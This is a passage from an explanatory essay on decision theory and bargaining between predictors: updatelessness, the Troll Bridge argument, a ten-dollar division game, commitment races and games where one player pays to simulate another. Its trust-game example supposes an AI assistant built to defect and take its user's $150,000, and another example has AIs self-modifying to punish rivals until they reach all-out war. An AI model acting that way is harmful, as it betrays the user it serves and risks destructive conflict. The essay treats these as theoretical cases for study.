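Another commenter, Richard Ngo, asked why the agent shouldn't apply the method to itself. The agent would use an even shorter run, of length *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use the beliefs from the run of length *f*(*n*), and would then use those beliefs to decide how to use the long run. In the example, the agent would use a run of 5 stages to decide how to choose a policy with the run of 20 stages.

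Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the same problem, answered that extra levels help in some cases but do not resolve the dilemma. They better protect the agent from facts it should not act on, but they leave the first decision to an even less informed inductor. He considered the general problem unsolvable. An agent could avoid both mistakes only if it already knew which information to take into account, and it would have to learn that by thinking or happen to start with the right beliefs. Soto's argument rules out a single rule that works for every agent in every environment. Some choices of *f* may still work well in the situations an agent is likely to meet, and he agreed that one could look for those.

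Demski's answer to Ngo was to follow human intuitions about which facts to set aside. He thought an agent that set aside too many might give control to beings we don't think exist, while one that set aside too few would miss opportunities to cooperate.

Soto developed the argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, objected there that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can go on learning, but said the difficulty is deciding in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Letting an action depend on more information helps the agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this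 tradeoff differently, and may therefore fail to cooperate.

One commenter proposed that an agent should set aside its observations but always take the results of its computations into account. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it loses the million in Drescher's problem because it learns the prediction by computing it. The commenter accepted such losses as rare, and thought the agent could often avoid them by binding itself in some other way. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between computations and observations, and pointed out that other agents might not respect it. In Demski's 2019 post, setting aside observations still seemed worthwhile to him and setting aside computations did not, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

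An agent might not stick to a policy that it chose when it knew so little. Demski expected that one could prove some result showing that it would, because a policy that would otherwise replace itself with another could often just imitate the other. He doubted that such a result would be satisfying, since the agent still couldn't keep thinking about which policy to use. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) covers the general question of when agents preserve their own properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

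### The Troll Bridge problem

Demski gives an example where he is fairly sure that policy selection fails however slowly *f* grows. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 5. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0. The agent should obviously cross whenever it isn't exploring.

Demski's argument that it won't uses Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

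1. Suppose the agent has a proof of S by the time it chooses its policy. It then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so its best policy is to stay.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S itself.
4. Having proved S, it stays off the bridge except when it explores, and those crossings seem to confirm that the bridge is dangerous.

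A smaller *f* only delays this, because the short run still grows with *n* and will eventually include the proof. Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it leaves the agent with half of what it could have had.

Demski said that he had not checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on FairBot and PrudentBot, didn't believe it. He suggested looking at what happens if a trader that wants to cross starts with 90% of the market's money. Demski answered that in some versions of logical induction, prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, so this trader would immediately lose its money. He agreed that somebody should check more carefully.

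A later post, *Troll Bridge*, compares the case with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because it treats crossing as evidence that its own reasoning has gone wrong. Most people find both refusals absurd. A partner that responded badly to exploration might deter an agent from a profitable trade in the same way.

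### Learning from repeated encounters

The main alternative to choosing early is to let the agent learn from experience that predictors respond to it. Asymptotic decision theory, the subject of Diffractor's post, is one attempt at this. The agent starts with a list of possible accounts of how its strategy determines its payoff, and discards any that give the wrong payoff for the strategy it is actually following. It then picks the remaining account with the highest achievable payoff and follows the best strategy according to that account.

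In Drescher's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's strategy, so an agent that learns to reason on that basis takes one box. It doesn't need to explore, so it avoids the false conclusion that exploring would lead it to.

The theory works only with a finite list of accounts, because an optimistic agent with an infinite list can go wrong forever. If pressing a button gives it an electric shock, it may keep pressing, because there is always another account on which the shocks are about to stop. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Diffractor could neither prove nor disprove that the agent does as well as it should, and suspected that it doesn't. One commenter proposed using a little computation to choose a strategy and a lot to carry it out. This is policy selection again, and the commenter admitted there was no standard way to decide how little to use. *Logical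 counterfactuals and differential privacy*, another attempt from 2018, now opens with its author's warning that it has major flaws.

Vanessa Kosoy replaced optimism with pessimism in infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel for agents in a world too complicated for them to describe fully. She described the theory in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst case within the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

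In Newcomb's problem, the agent can adopt the hypothesis that the predictor may predict anything, but that a false prediction would give the agent an infinite payoff. If the predictor is never wrong, nothing the agent sees will contradict this hypothesis. A false prediction can't be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be correct and takes one box.

Kosoy acknowledged that this fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it were full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so it cannot prove the prediction false. Drescher's predictor predicts what the agent will actually do, so every round tests it.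 But it is weak and may make mistakes, and a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that it is always right.

Demski worried that an agent that learns might never settle on one choice in a long series of encounters with a weak predictor. While it takes both boxes, it is attracted to the hypothesis that one-boxing would change the prediction. Once it takes one box, it is attracted to the hypothesis that the prediction is fixed and that it could get another $1,000 by taking both.

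They also disagreed about what the agent should do if later rounds matter little to it. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round if the agent then goes back to one box. This is worthwhile only if the agent values the next round less than a thousandth as much as this one. Kosoy held that an agent that cares so little about later rounds should take both boxes, because doing so serves its preferences. By the same reasoning, an agent facing its last problem of this kind should also take both.

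Demski accepted this for a predictor whose guess is fixed or depends only on past rounds. He objected that a predictor that can examine the agent's code will see that the agent will take both boxes in the last round, and will leave the opaque box empty. The agent then has less reason to take one box in the round before, and the loss can spread backwards through many rounds. Kosoy replied that the agent would have to learn that the predictor was this good, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and would then also learn to take one box. She is right that an agent can't just assume a predictor is reliable. But an agent that has learned about predictors elsewhere can still meet one for the last time, and it would still benefit then from a disposition to take one box.

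Demski also suggested that the agent could spend some of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It might notice that it does better when it decides early, and then decide early in the real problem. If it noticed too late, its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described how her own approach could achieve something similar. In each round, the predictor tries to simulate the agent and succeeds unless the agent runs a program too computationally demanding for the predictor to simulate. If the simulation fails, the predictor might defect by default. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no such programs, which guarantees the agent the payoff of mutual cooperation. It could also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's own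 state. That hypothesis doesn't specify what the state will be, so in the worst case it guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection, and the agent prefers to rely on the first. For this to work, the agent must start out willing to believe that running a program can have side effects, and it would then learn from experience when to stop thinking.

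## Dividing ten dollars with a perfect predictor

Two parties that both gain from a trade usually still have to settle how much each gets. In the trades considered so far, the terms were fixed, and the strong agent could only keep to them or defect. In 2011 Slepnev described a game in which the players bargain only over the terms. The strong agent does badly in this game too, this time because it gives way.

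Soares and Fallenstein present the game with a human as the weak player and a UDT agent as the strong one. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, and has only heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

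The human reasons that writing 9 is safe because the agent will foresee it and write 1. The agent does so, and the human gets $9 while the agent gets $1. To Soares and Fallenstein, the human's inability to predict the agent seems to give the human an "epistemic high ground". They find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

### Why nine is safe

If the human writes any number up to 9, the agent does best by writing the number that brings the sum to 10. A larger number would get it nothing, and a smaller one would get it less money.

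| Human writes | Agent's best answer | Human receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise nothing | Nothing |

So the human decides how the money is divided. They write 9 rather than 10 because the agent has no reason to answer 10 with 0.

The pair of 9 and 1 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own number. The other ten pairs that add up to 10, including 5 and 5, are also equilibria. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players write 10 and neither can earn anything by changing only their own number. The rules don't favour any of these. The human gets one of the best equilibria for them because the agent works out the human's number before choosing its own, and the human knows that it will.

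The LessWrong user Gram_Stone restated the game in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One commenter observed that the result would be the same if one player showed their number and left the room before the other chose. Another objected that the human must also be a perfect predictor, since the human correctly foresees that the agent will write 1. Gram_Stone answered that the human only knows how accurate the agent is, and could not foresee the choice of an agent that predicted badly. In the same discussion, Slepnev recommended Drescher's problem as the best informal explanation of the difference between the two kinds of prediction.

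As in Drescher's problem, the strong agent treats the choice it has computed as fixed and responds as well as it can. Here its best response is to ask for less, so the human asks for more. No money goes to waste this time, and the deal is stable because neither player wants to back out, but the split is very unequal.

An imperfect predictor can end up in the same position. Suppose the agent foresees a demand for $9 with probability *p* and then writes 1, but otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 earns the human $9*p* on average, while writing 5 guarantees $5, so the human should write 9 if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. Above that level, better prediction by the agent only makes writing 9 safer for the human.

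### How close the game is to Chicken

In Gram_Stone's version, each player writes a number from 0 to 3, and both receive nothing if the sum is above 3. Only the choices 1 and 2 matter. Each cell gives the human's payoff first.

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Human writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Gram_Stone compared this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 as cooperating and 2 as defecting. Unlike in that game, a player who knows the other will write 2 does better by writing 1, which earns $1 instead of nothing.

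Several commenters thought the game was closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. As in Slepnev's game, the best response to an opponent who won't give way is to give way yourself. The match is not exact, because a driver who swerves loses less face if the other swerves too, whereas a player who writes 1 gets $1 either way.

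Chicken is known for rewarding this sort of ignorance. One commenter pointed out that God loses at Chicken, because a human opponent can resolve not to swerve and God will know it. The commenter supposed that God would change the payoffs or refuse to play, but an agent that is only very good at predicting may be unable to do either.

Another commenter noted that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver, and concluded that stupidity can be an advantage. A third replied that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose. The human in Slepnev's game does have something to lose, because they want the money and would get nothing if the agent stood firm. They win only because they expect the agent to give in.

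The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people gain by visibly removing some of their own options. In his examples, as a commenter recalled them, a player usually does this to reassure the other side, and both benefit. In the ten-dollar game, only the human benefits from removing the option of accepting less. The human doesn't need to sign or announce anything, because the agent can see the decision in its simulation.

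### Refusing an unequal split

A commenter asked why the agent doesn't modify itself to always write 9. A more modest policy is to write 5 whatever the human writes, refusing any demand for more than half.

If the human foresees this policy, they write 5, because that gets them $5 and writing 9 gets them nothing. The agent then gets $5 instead of $1. If the human doesn't foresee it, they write 9 as before, the sum is 14, and neither player gets anything. Suppose the human foresees the policy with probability *r* and writes 9 otherwise. The agent gets 5*r* dollars on average by refusing and $1 by giving way, so refusing is better only if *r* is above one in five.

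The human in Soares and Fallenstein's example has only heard that the agent predicts well. The human would have heard the same about an agent that refuses unequal splits, and so would write 9 in either case. If they meet only once, an agent that refuses loses $1 and gains nothing. Refusing helps only if the human has some evidence of it beforehand, such as the agent's code, an argument the human can follow, or the record of similar agents in similar games.

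The human's reasoning also has a gap between "it will predict that I write 9" and "it will write 1", because an agent can predict a demand and still refuse it. The inference is correct for a proof-based UDT agent, which can prove from the simulation that the human writes 9 and then finds that writing 1 gives it the most money. It would be wrong for an agent that had decided to refuse before running the simulation, and the human would then lose $5 by relying on it.

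Soares and Fallenstein discuss a case of blackmail in which a policy of refusing works. A researcher has a computer virus that, if released, will cost both the researcher and a wealthy agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its source code and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent would pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that selects policies refuses to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it.

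The agent that refuses never suffers for it, because the person making the demand is an excellent predictor. In Slepnev's game, the human making the demand is a poor one. A strong agent can therefore safely refuse a blackmailer who understands it, but it loses by refusing one who doesn't.

By the same arithmetic, the agent might go further and always write 9. It gets $9 from a human who foresees this and writes 1, so the policy beats giving way when *r* is above one in nine. The human would then have been better off not learning the agent's policy. Either player can have the advantage, as long as the other has learned its policy and is willing to adapt.

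### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky proposed a response between giving way and refusing outright. His example is the Ultimatum Game, where a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. If the proposer demands $6 out of $10 and the responder considers $5 fair, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5.

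The same rule works for any demand *d* above 5. The agent accepts with a probability just below 5/*d*, so the demand is worth just under $5 on average.

| Demand | Accept with probability just below | Demander expects just under | Agent expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.83 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 0.71 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 0.63 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 0.56 | $5 | $0.56 |

In Slepnev's game, the agent can simulate the human, see that they will write 9, and then write 1 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. A human who writes 9 can expect $4.95, five cents less than they would get by writing 5. The human only has to foresee these odds, not which number the agent will write.

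Randomised refusal also costs the agent much less when the human hasn't heard of its policy. The agent loses 45 cents on average, instead of the whole $1 it would lose by refusing outright. If the human foresees the policy with probability *r*, the agent expects 5*r* + 0.55(1 − *r*), which is more than $1 when *r* is above about 0.10. That is half the threshold for outright refusal.

The rule also allows deals between players who disagree in good faith about what is fair. If one player sincerely thinks they deserve $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, they would never make a deal if the second player always refused, but under Yudkowsky's rule they make one about five times in six. He wrote that he was "not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5". He also thought that nobody could get around the rule by committing to a demand earlier, because the odds of a deal depend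 only on how much they demand.

The rule depends on an idea of what is fair. When two players in identical roles divide ten dollars, $5 each is an obvious candidate. A trade of space for time between two universes has no obvious midpoint, and players with different ideas of fairness will sometimes refuse each other even though both follow the rule.

Dai doubted that the idea would generalise. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 with little progress, and he said he could not turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He had been describing properties that a solution ought to have, and he thought they ruled out the idea that the computationally weaker player should win.

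### Moving first without a clock

Yudkowsky was replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, who described a more general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. Kokotajlo thinks that consequentialists are especially prone to such races. He uses the word for agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they fear for their reputation.

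The player who commits first can get nearly everything against a coward. In a game of Chicken, for instance, a driver wins by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. "First" here refers to what writers on the subject call logical time, the order in which each agent learns about the other, rather than clock time. Each agent has its own order, and a consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

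Suppose the agent simulates the human on Monday, writes 1 and seals the envelope. The human writes 9 on Tuesday. The agent wrote its number first, but the human moved first in logical time, because the agent's number depends on the human's and the human chose without working out anything specific about the agent. A strong agent tends to move late in logical time because it finds out so much before it acts.

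An agent that understands this will want to commit before it learns too much. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so agents that expect to bargain have a reason to become updateless early. They would choose better commitments if they all waited and learned more about each other, but each one gains by committing before the others. Bluffing doesn't help when other agents can inspect one's reasoning, so agents have even more reason to commit in earnest.

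The worst case is when two agents make commitments without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each makes a request that is reasonable by its own standard but counts as bullying by the other's. Neither can back down, and they end up in all-out war.

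The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards, and they often agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. If two players divide $10 and either could receive all of it, both solutions give each player $5.

Now suppose that one player can't receive more than $6, and that the players may ask for cents. The product is still largest at $5 each, so the Nash solution doesn't change. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player 62.5% of their maximum, which is $6.25 of $10 for the unrestricted player and $3.75 of $6 for the restricted player. If the unrestricted player insists on $6.25 and the restricted player insists on $5, the demands exceed $10 and both get nothing, even though each asked only for what they considered fair. If the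 restricted player instead used Yudkowsky's rule, they would accept a demand of $6.25 almost 80% of the time.

One objection is that agents clever enough to matter would see such a disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and that the latter would lead them to commit earlier than would otherwise be wise. Another objection is that damaging fights are rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an artificial agent might only need to change its code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit himself to anything. He isn't sure the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more thought.

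### Twelve equilibria and no way to choose

Demski argued in his 2019 post that UDT, which was meant to tell an agent which policy is best, doesn't tell two UDT agents how to divide $10. A UDT agent has the advantage against an opponent that looks first and then adapts, because it can adopt a demanding policy and let the opponent respond. It would like to be in this position in every game, but two UDT agents playing each other can't both be in it.

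Each agent then has to choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. Demski compared this to requiring everybody to write their decision on a slip of paper without peeking, which he thought was a bad way to coordinate. If both agents adopt "write 9", they get nothing. If both adopt "write whatever brings the sum to 10", neither policy determines a number until the other does. "Write 5" works well for both, but only if each has some reason to expect the other to choose it.

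An agent might try to get ahead by choosing a policy for responding to other agents' policies, or a policy for responding to those higher-level policies. Demski pointed out that each added level makes the decision more complicated, while agents trying to choose before everyone else have less time to decide and more reason to make simple choices that others can predict. He called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

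Agents that choose early give up the experience of earlier rounds, but even that experience would not settle the division. According to the folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, because each can punish the other for departing from it. In the ten-dollar game, they might settle permanently on 5 and 5, or on 9 and 1. Repetition makes cooperation easier to reach, but it also gives the players even more outcomes to choose from.

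Slepnev replied that multiplayer games may have no best player, since the best way to play depends on who else exists. Another commenter supported this by arguing that when a game has several equilibria and the players may aim for different ones, no single strategy does best against everyone.

The ten-dollar game is an example of this. The best number to write is 1 against somebody who always writes 9, but 9 against somebody who always gives way. Demski accepted that no strategy wins against every opponent. He wanted something weaker, a theory that treats other players as just another part of the world an agent is uncertain about. A lone agent unsure of its environment can still find the best choice given its uncertainty. Demski knew of no equally satisfying account for games, and he suspected that finding one would require a large departure from UDT.

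### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. According to the post, an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other agent and sees what that agent has committed to, and before its own deliberation grows too long for the other agent to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so an agent can think about bargaining for as long as it needs, choose a sensible commitment, bind itself to it, and only then simulate the other agent.

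The post also proposes a commitment that keeps misjudgements from becoming disasters. Two sides divide a pie without looking at each other's demands. If each asks for 49%, both get what they want. Suppose each asks for 51% instead. They start with half each, and both follow two rules:

1. Destroy whatever the other side has above 49%. This brings each side from 50% down to 49%.
2. Destroy a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which one's own share falls short of 51%. At 49% each side is 2 points short, so each destroys another 1% and both have 48%. Both are now 3 points short, so each destroys another 0.5%, and so on.

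The shares settle at 47%, where each side is 4 points short and has destroyed 2% under the second rule. Asking for 2 points too much leaves each side 3 points below an even split, an unpleasant loss but much smaller than the loss from outright conflict.

The second rule is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, a side could demand 70% on the off chance that its partner had asked for only 30%. If the gamble failed, it would still keep 49%, about as much as it could have got with a more modest demand. With the second rule, a failed gamble leaves it worse off.

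Within days of posting the argument, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might refuse all excessive demands except unconditional ones made by partners who hadn't yet realised that it makes this exception. The exception seems harmless because it saves the agent from pointless losses against such partners and can't encourage anyone to become one, since it excludes everyone who knows about it. But if many agents add the exception, making a blind ultimatum becomes a winning strategy for those who don't know that it is, and the race may begin again. The author still thought the two rules could keep a small overlap from escalating, but no longer claimed that avoiding the race was easy.

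The exception covers somebody who writes 9 out of habit, but apparently not the human in Slepnev's game, who writes 9 because they believe the agent will give way. The agent therefore has to work out why its partner wrote 9 before it knows whether to refuse. A strong agent may be able to do this by studying the simulation closely. It faces the same problem when it must tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one.

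A commenter argued that a refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become stubborn, not at the stubborn party. If players often turned themselves into rocks to win, other players would learn to distrust rocks and refuse them too, and the trick would stop working. The post's author thought this might be a better account than their own. But the commenter's account requires the refusal to influence a simpler mind that can't simulate the agent, and the author was unsure how that could happen. One possibility is that both minds rely on some of the same simple patterns of reasoning, which even the weaker one can follow.

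Kokotajlo expects capable agents to handle these situations better than people do. He noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Dai was less hopeful, because people give in to threats fairly often and agents that learn from or defer to people might do no better. The kidnapping example also depends on an authority that can find and punish kidnappers. Agents that never have contact would need a substitute for that authority, and the only one proposed so far is a predictable habit of refusing threats.

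### Making a clash less costly

The parties could keep their demands and change what happens when those demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

Suppose two programs play the ten-dollar game, both have committed to writing 6, and each can read the other's code. They would normally get nothing. But each might also contain a rule that applies only if the other program contains it too. Under this rule, if the two numbers add up to more than 10, each program replaces its own number with 10 minus the other's original number. Each then writes 4 and gets $4. Otherwise the rule changes nothing, so neither program can lose by having it, as long as both make the same initial demands they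 would have made without it.

That condition is difficult to meet. A player who is certain that the rule will apply can't do better than to write 10, because if the other player writes *n*, the rule gives the first player 10 − *n*, the most they could have had. When both players see this, both write 10 and get nothing, so they would have been better off without the rule. To be safe, each player must check that the other hasn't raised their demand because of the rule. A strong agent might do this by working out what its partner would have written without the rule, but a weak agent would find it much harder to check a strong one.

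The rule also changes what happens when the human writes 9 and the agent refuses to give way by writing 5. The agent gets $1, the same as if it had given way, so refusing no longer costs it anything. The human gets $5, so writing 9 is no longer better than writing 5. This benefits the agent, but a human who had been getting $9 from an agent that always gave way would be worse off once the agent started refusing, and so would have no reason to adopt the rule. Whether such a rule makes everyone better off depends on what the players would have done without it, and in a commitment race they may disagree about that.

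A researcher who works on safe Pareto improvements suggested that people could leave the choice of a bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems later, provided that these safeguards were in place first. Kokotajlo agreed that much of the question could wait. The division would still be unsettled, though, because a safe Pareto improvement only limits what the parties lose if they fail to agree.

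### Declining to predict

The agent could also choose not to simulate the human. The human writes 9 because they expect the agent to see the 9 and adapt to it. Without the simulation, the agent can't adapt to the human's number, so if it would write 5 by default, the human's best number is 5.

In this game, declining to predict pays exactly as much as a fixed policy of writing 5. The agent gets $5 if the human knows that it won't predict, and nothing if the human writes 9 regardless, so declining is again worthwhile only if the probability that the human knows is above one in five. Its main advantage over the fixed policy is that the agent never learns that writing 1 would get it a dollar, so it isn't tempted to do so. It may also be easier for the agent to convince a weak partner that it hasn't run a long calculation than that it has run one and will ignore the result.

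But the agent then can't use the information. It can't take $7 from a human who writes 3, and it can't apply Yudkowsky's rule, whose odds depend on the size of the demand. In trades where the weak side is a conditional cooperator, the agent also can't check that the weak side has cooperated before cooperating itself.

An agent may not have full control over whether it predicts its partner, either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* raises the concern that an agent thinking hard about what to commit to might accidentally imagine its partner accurately. The human in Slepnev's game is easy to imagine because their whole argument fits into two sentences, so an agent could guess the 9 without running any simulation. As a partial remedy, Kokotajlo suggested that the agent keep studying bargaining in general but put off thinking about what particular exploitative agents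 might do until it has adopted a good strategy.

A commenter on Soto's 2024 post argued that the agent should instead make itself safe to inform. Learning that the other driver has committed to going straight doesn't force an agent to swerve. Under this proposal, two programs first try to agree on the outcome that is best overall. If that fails, each limits its partner to slightly less than what it considers the partner's fair payoff, and otherwise does as well as it can for itself. A program that does this can safely learn anything about its partner, because nothing it learns will make it profitable for the partner to demand more than that limit. Soto replied that only a completely updateless agent could be safe to inform in every case, though he allowed that many facts might be safe to learn in practice.

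An agent that doesn't predict its partner also has to rely on assumptions about it. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies interactions without contact between agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. A commenter credited the note with showing that some language models tend towards "superrational" reasoning, in which a player cooperates because it expects similar players to make the same decision. This seems to help such models cooperate with exact copies of themselves. The commenter warned that it may not be enough between different models, because a model that merely assumes the others reason as it does can lose to models that reason differently. The commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5, the note's main example, is vulnerable in this way.

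In the ten-dollar game, the corresponding mistake is to write 5 on the assumption that the human will reason the same way, when the human is about to write 9. The agent could discover this by running the simulation, but it has to weigh the dollar it would save by doing so against the four extra dollars it would get from a human who knows that it never runs the simulation.

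## Games in which one player can pay to simulate the other

The agent in the ten-dollar game can simulate the human for free. Prediction usually takes time or money, though, and a player who has to pay for a prediction may prefer to risk acting without one. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player faces this choice.

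These games add one option to an ordinary two-player game. One player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost *c* to learn exactly which action the other player will take, and then respond to it. If the simulator doesn't pay, it chooses without knowing the other's action, as in the original game. The other player knows that this option exists, but either can't tell whether the simulator has used it or can't react if it has. Both players have their own goals, whereas the predictor's behaviour in Newcomb's problem is part of the set-up.

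The definition also requires the simulator to use the information to choose its own best response, so it never carries out a threat that would hurt it. It therefore treats the other player's choice as fixed, as the strong agent does in the earlier cases, and could not refuse a demand for $9.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to defect, in which case it takes all $150,000. Alice can also decline the offer. To win her trust, Bobble shares some of the assistant's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in isolation and see what it will do.

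The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. If she simulates the assistant, she trusts it when it is going to cooperate and walks out when it is going to defect.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts it. Alice expects this and walks out, so neither gains anything.

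With simulation, we might hope that Alice would always check and Bobble would always cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. The equilibrium in which they do business therefore has both of them randomising:

- Suppose Bobble defects with probability *d*. Compared with blind trust, simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble defects. She is willing to do either only if 100*d* = 7, so *d* is 7%.
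- Suppose Alice simulates with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating in either case. By defecting, it gets 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. It is willing to do either only if 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* is 5/6.

Alice can then expect 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble 25, so both do better than if she walked out. On average, Bobble earns no more by occasionally defecting than it would by cooperating, but if it never defected, Alice would have no reason to keep checking.

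If the programmer charged only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs haven't changed. Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's expected gain would rise to 23.75. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of threshold costs, a small change in the cost of simulation changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's. In this game, Alice's expected gain is 25 − 1.25*c*, so simulation is no use to her once it costs more than 20.

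Simulation makes trust possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome can still occur. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the chance of finding a cooperative assistant isn't worth $7,000, so Alice walks out without checking and Bobble has no reason to change.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

The main positive theorem covers generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player who might be simulated could first commit publicly to an action. Bobble, for example, would commit to cooperating, Alice would trust it, and each would get 25. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is cheap enough, any such game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in every equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also requires that whenever the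 simulator has several equally good responses, the other player gets the same payoff from each.

So simulation can help both players when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, but in other games it can harm them both. Suppose the first player proposes a joint business and the second decides whether to accept. If they go ahead, the business succeeds and is worth 100 to each. The second player then puts the profit in an account with a four-letter password, and the first can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If the guess is correct, the first player gets 200 and the second gets −10. If it is wrong, the first player goes to jail and gets −999, while the second gets 123.

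Without simulation, the first player is almost certain to guess wrong among the 456,976 possible passwords, so they leave the account alone and both players end up with 100. With simulation, the first player can learn which password the second will choose. Stealing then yields 200 minus the cost of simulating, which is more than 100 if simulating costs less than 100. The second player foresees the theft and turns down the proposal, so both lose the benefits of the business. The first player would give up the ability to simulate if the second could be sure it was gone.

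Simulation can also hurt only the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In the following game, the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

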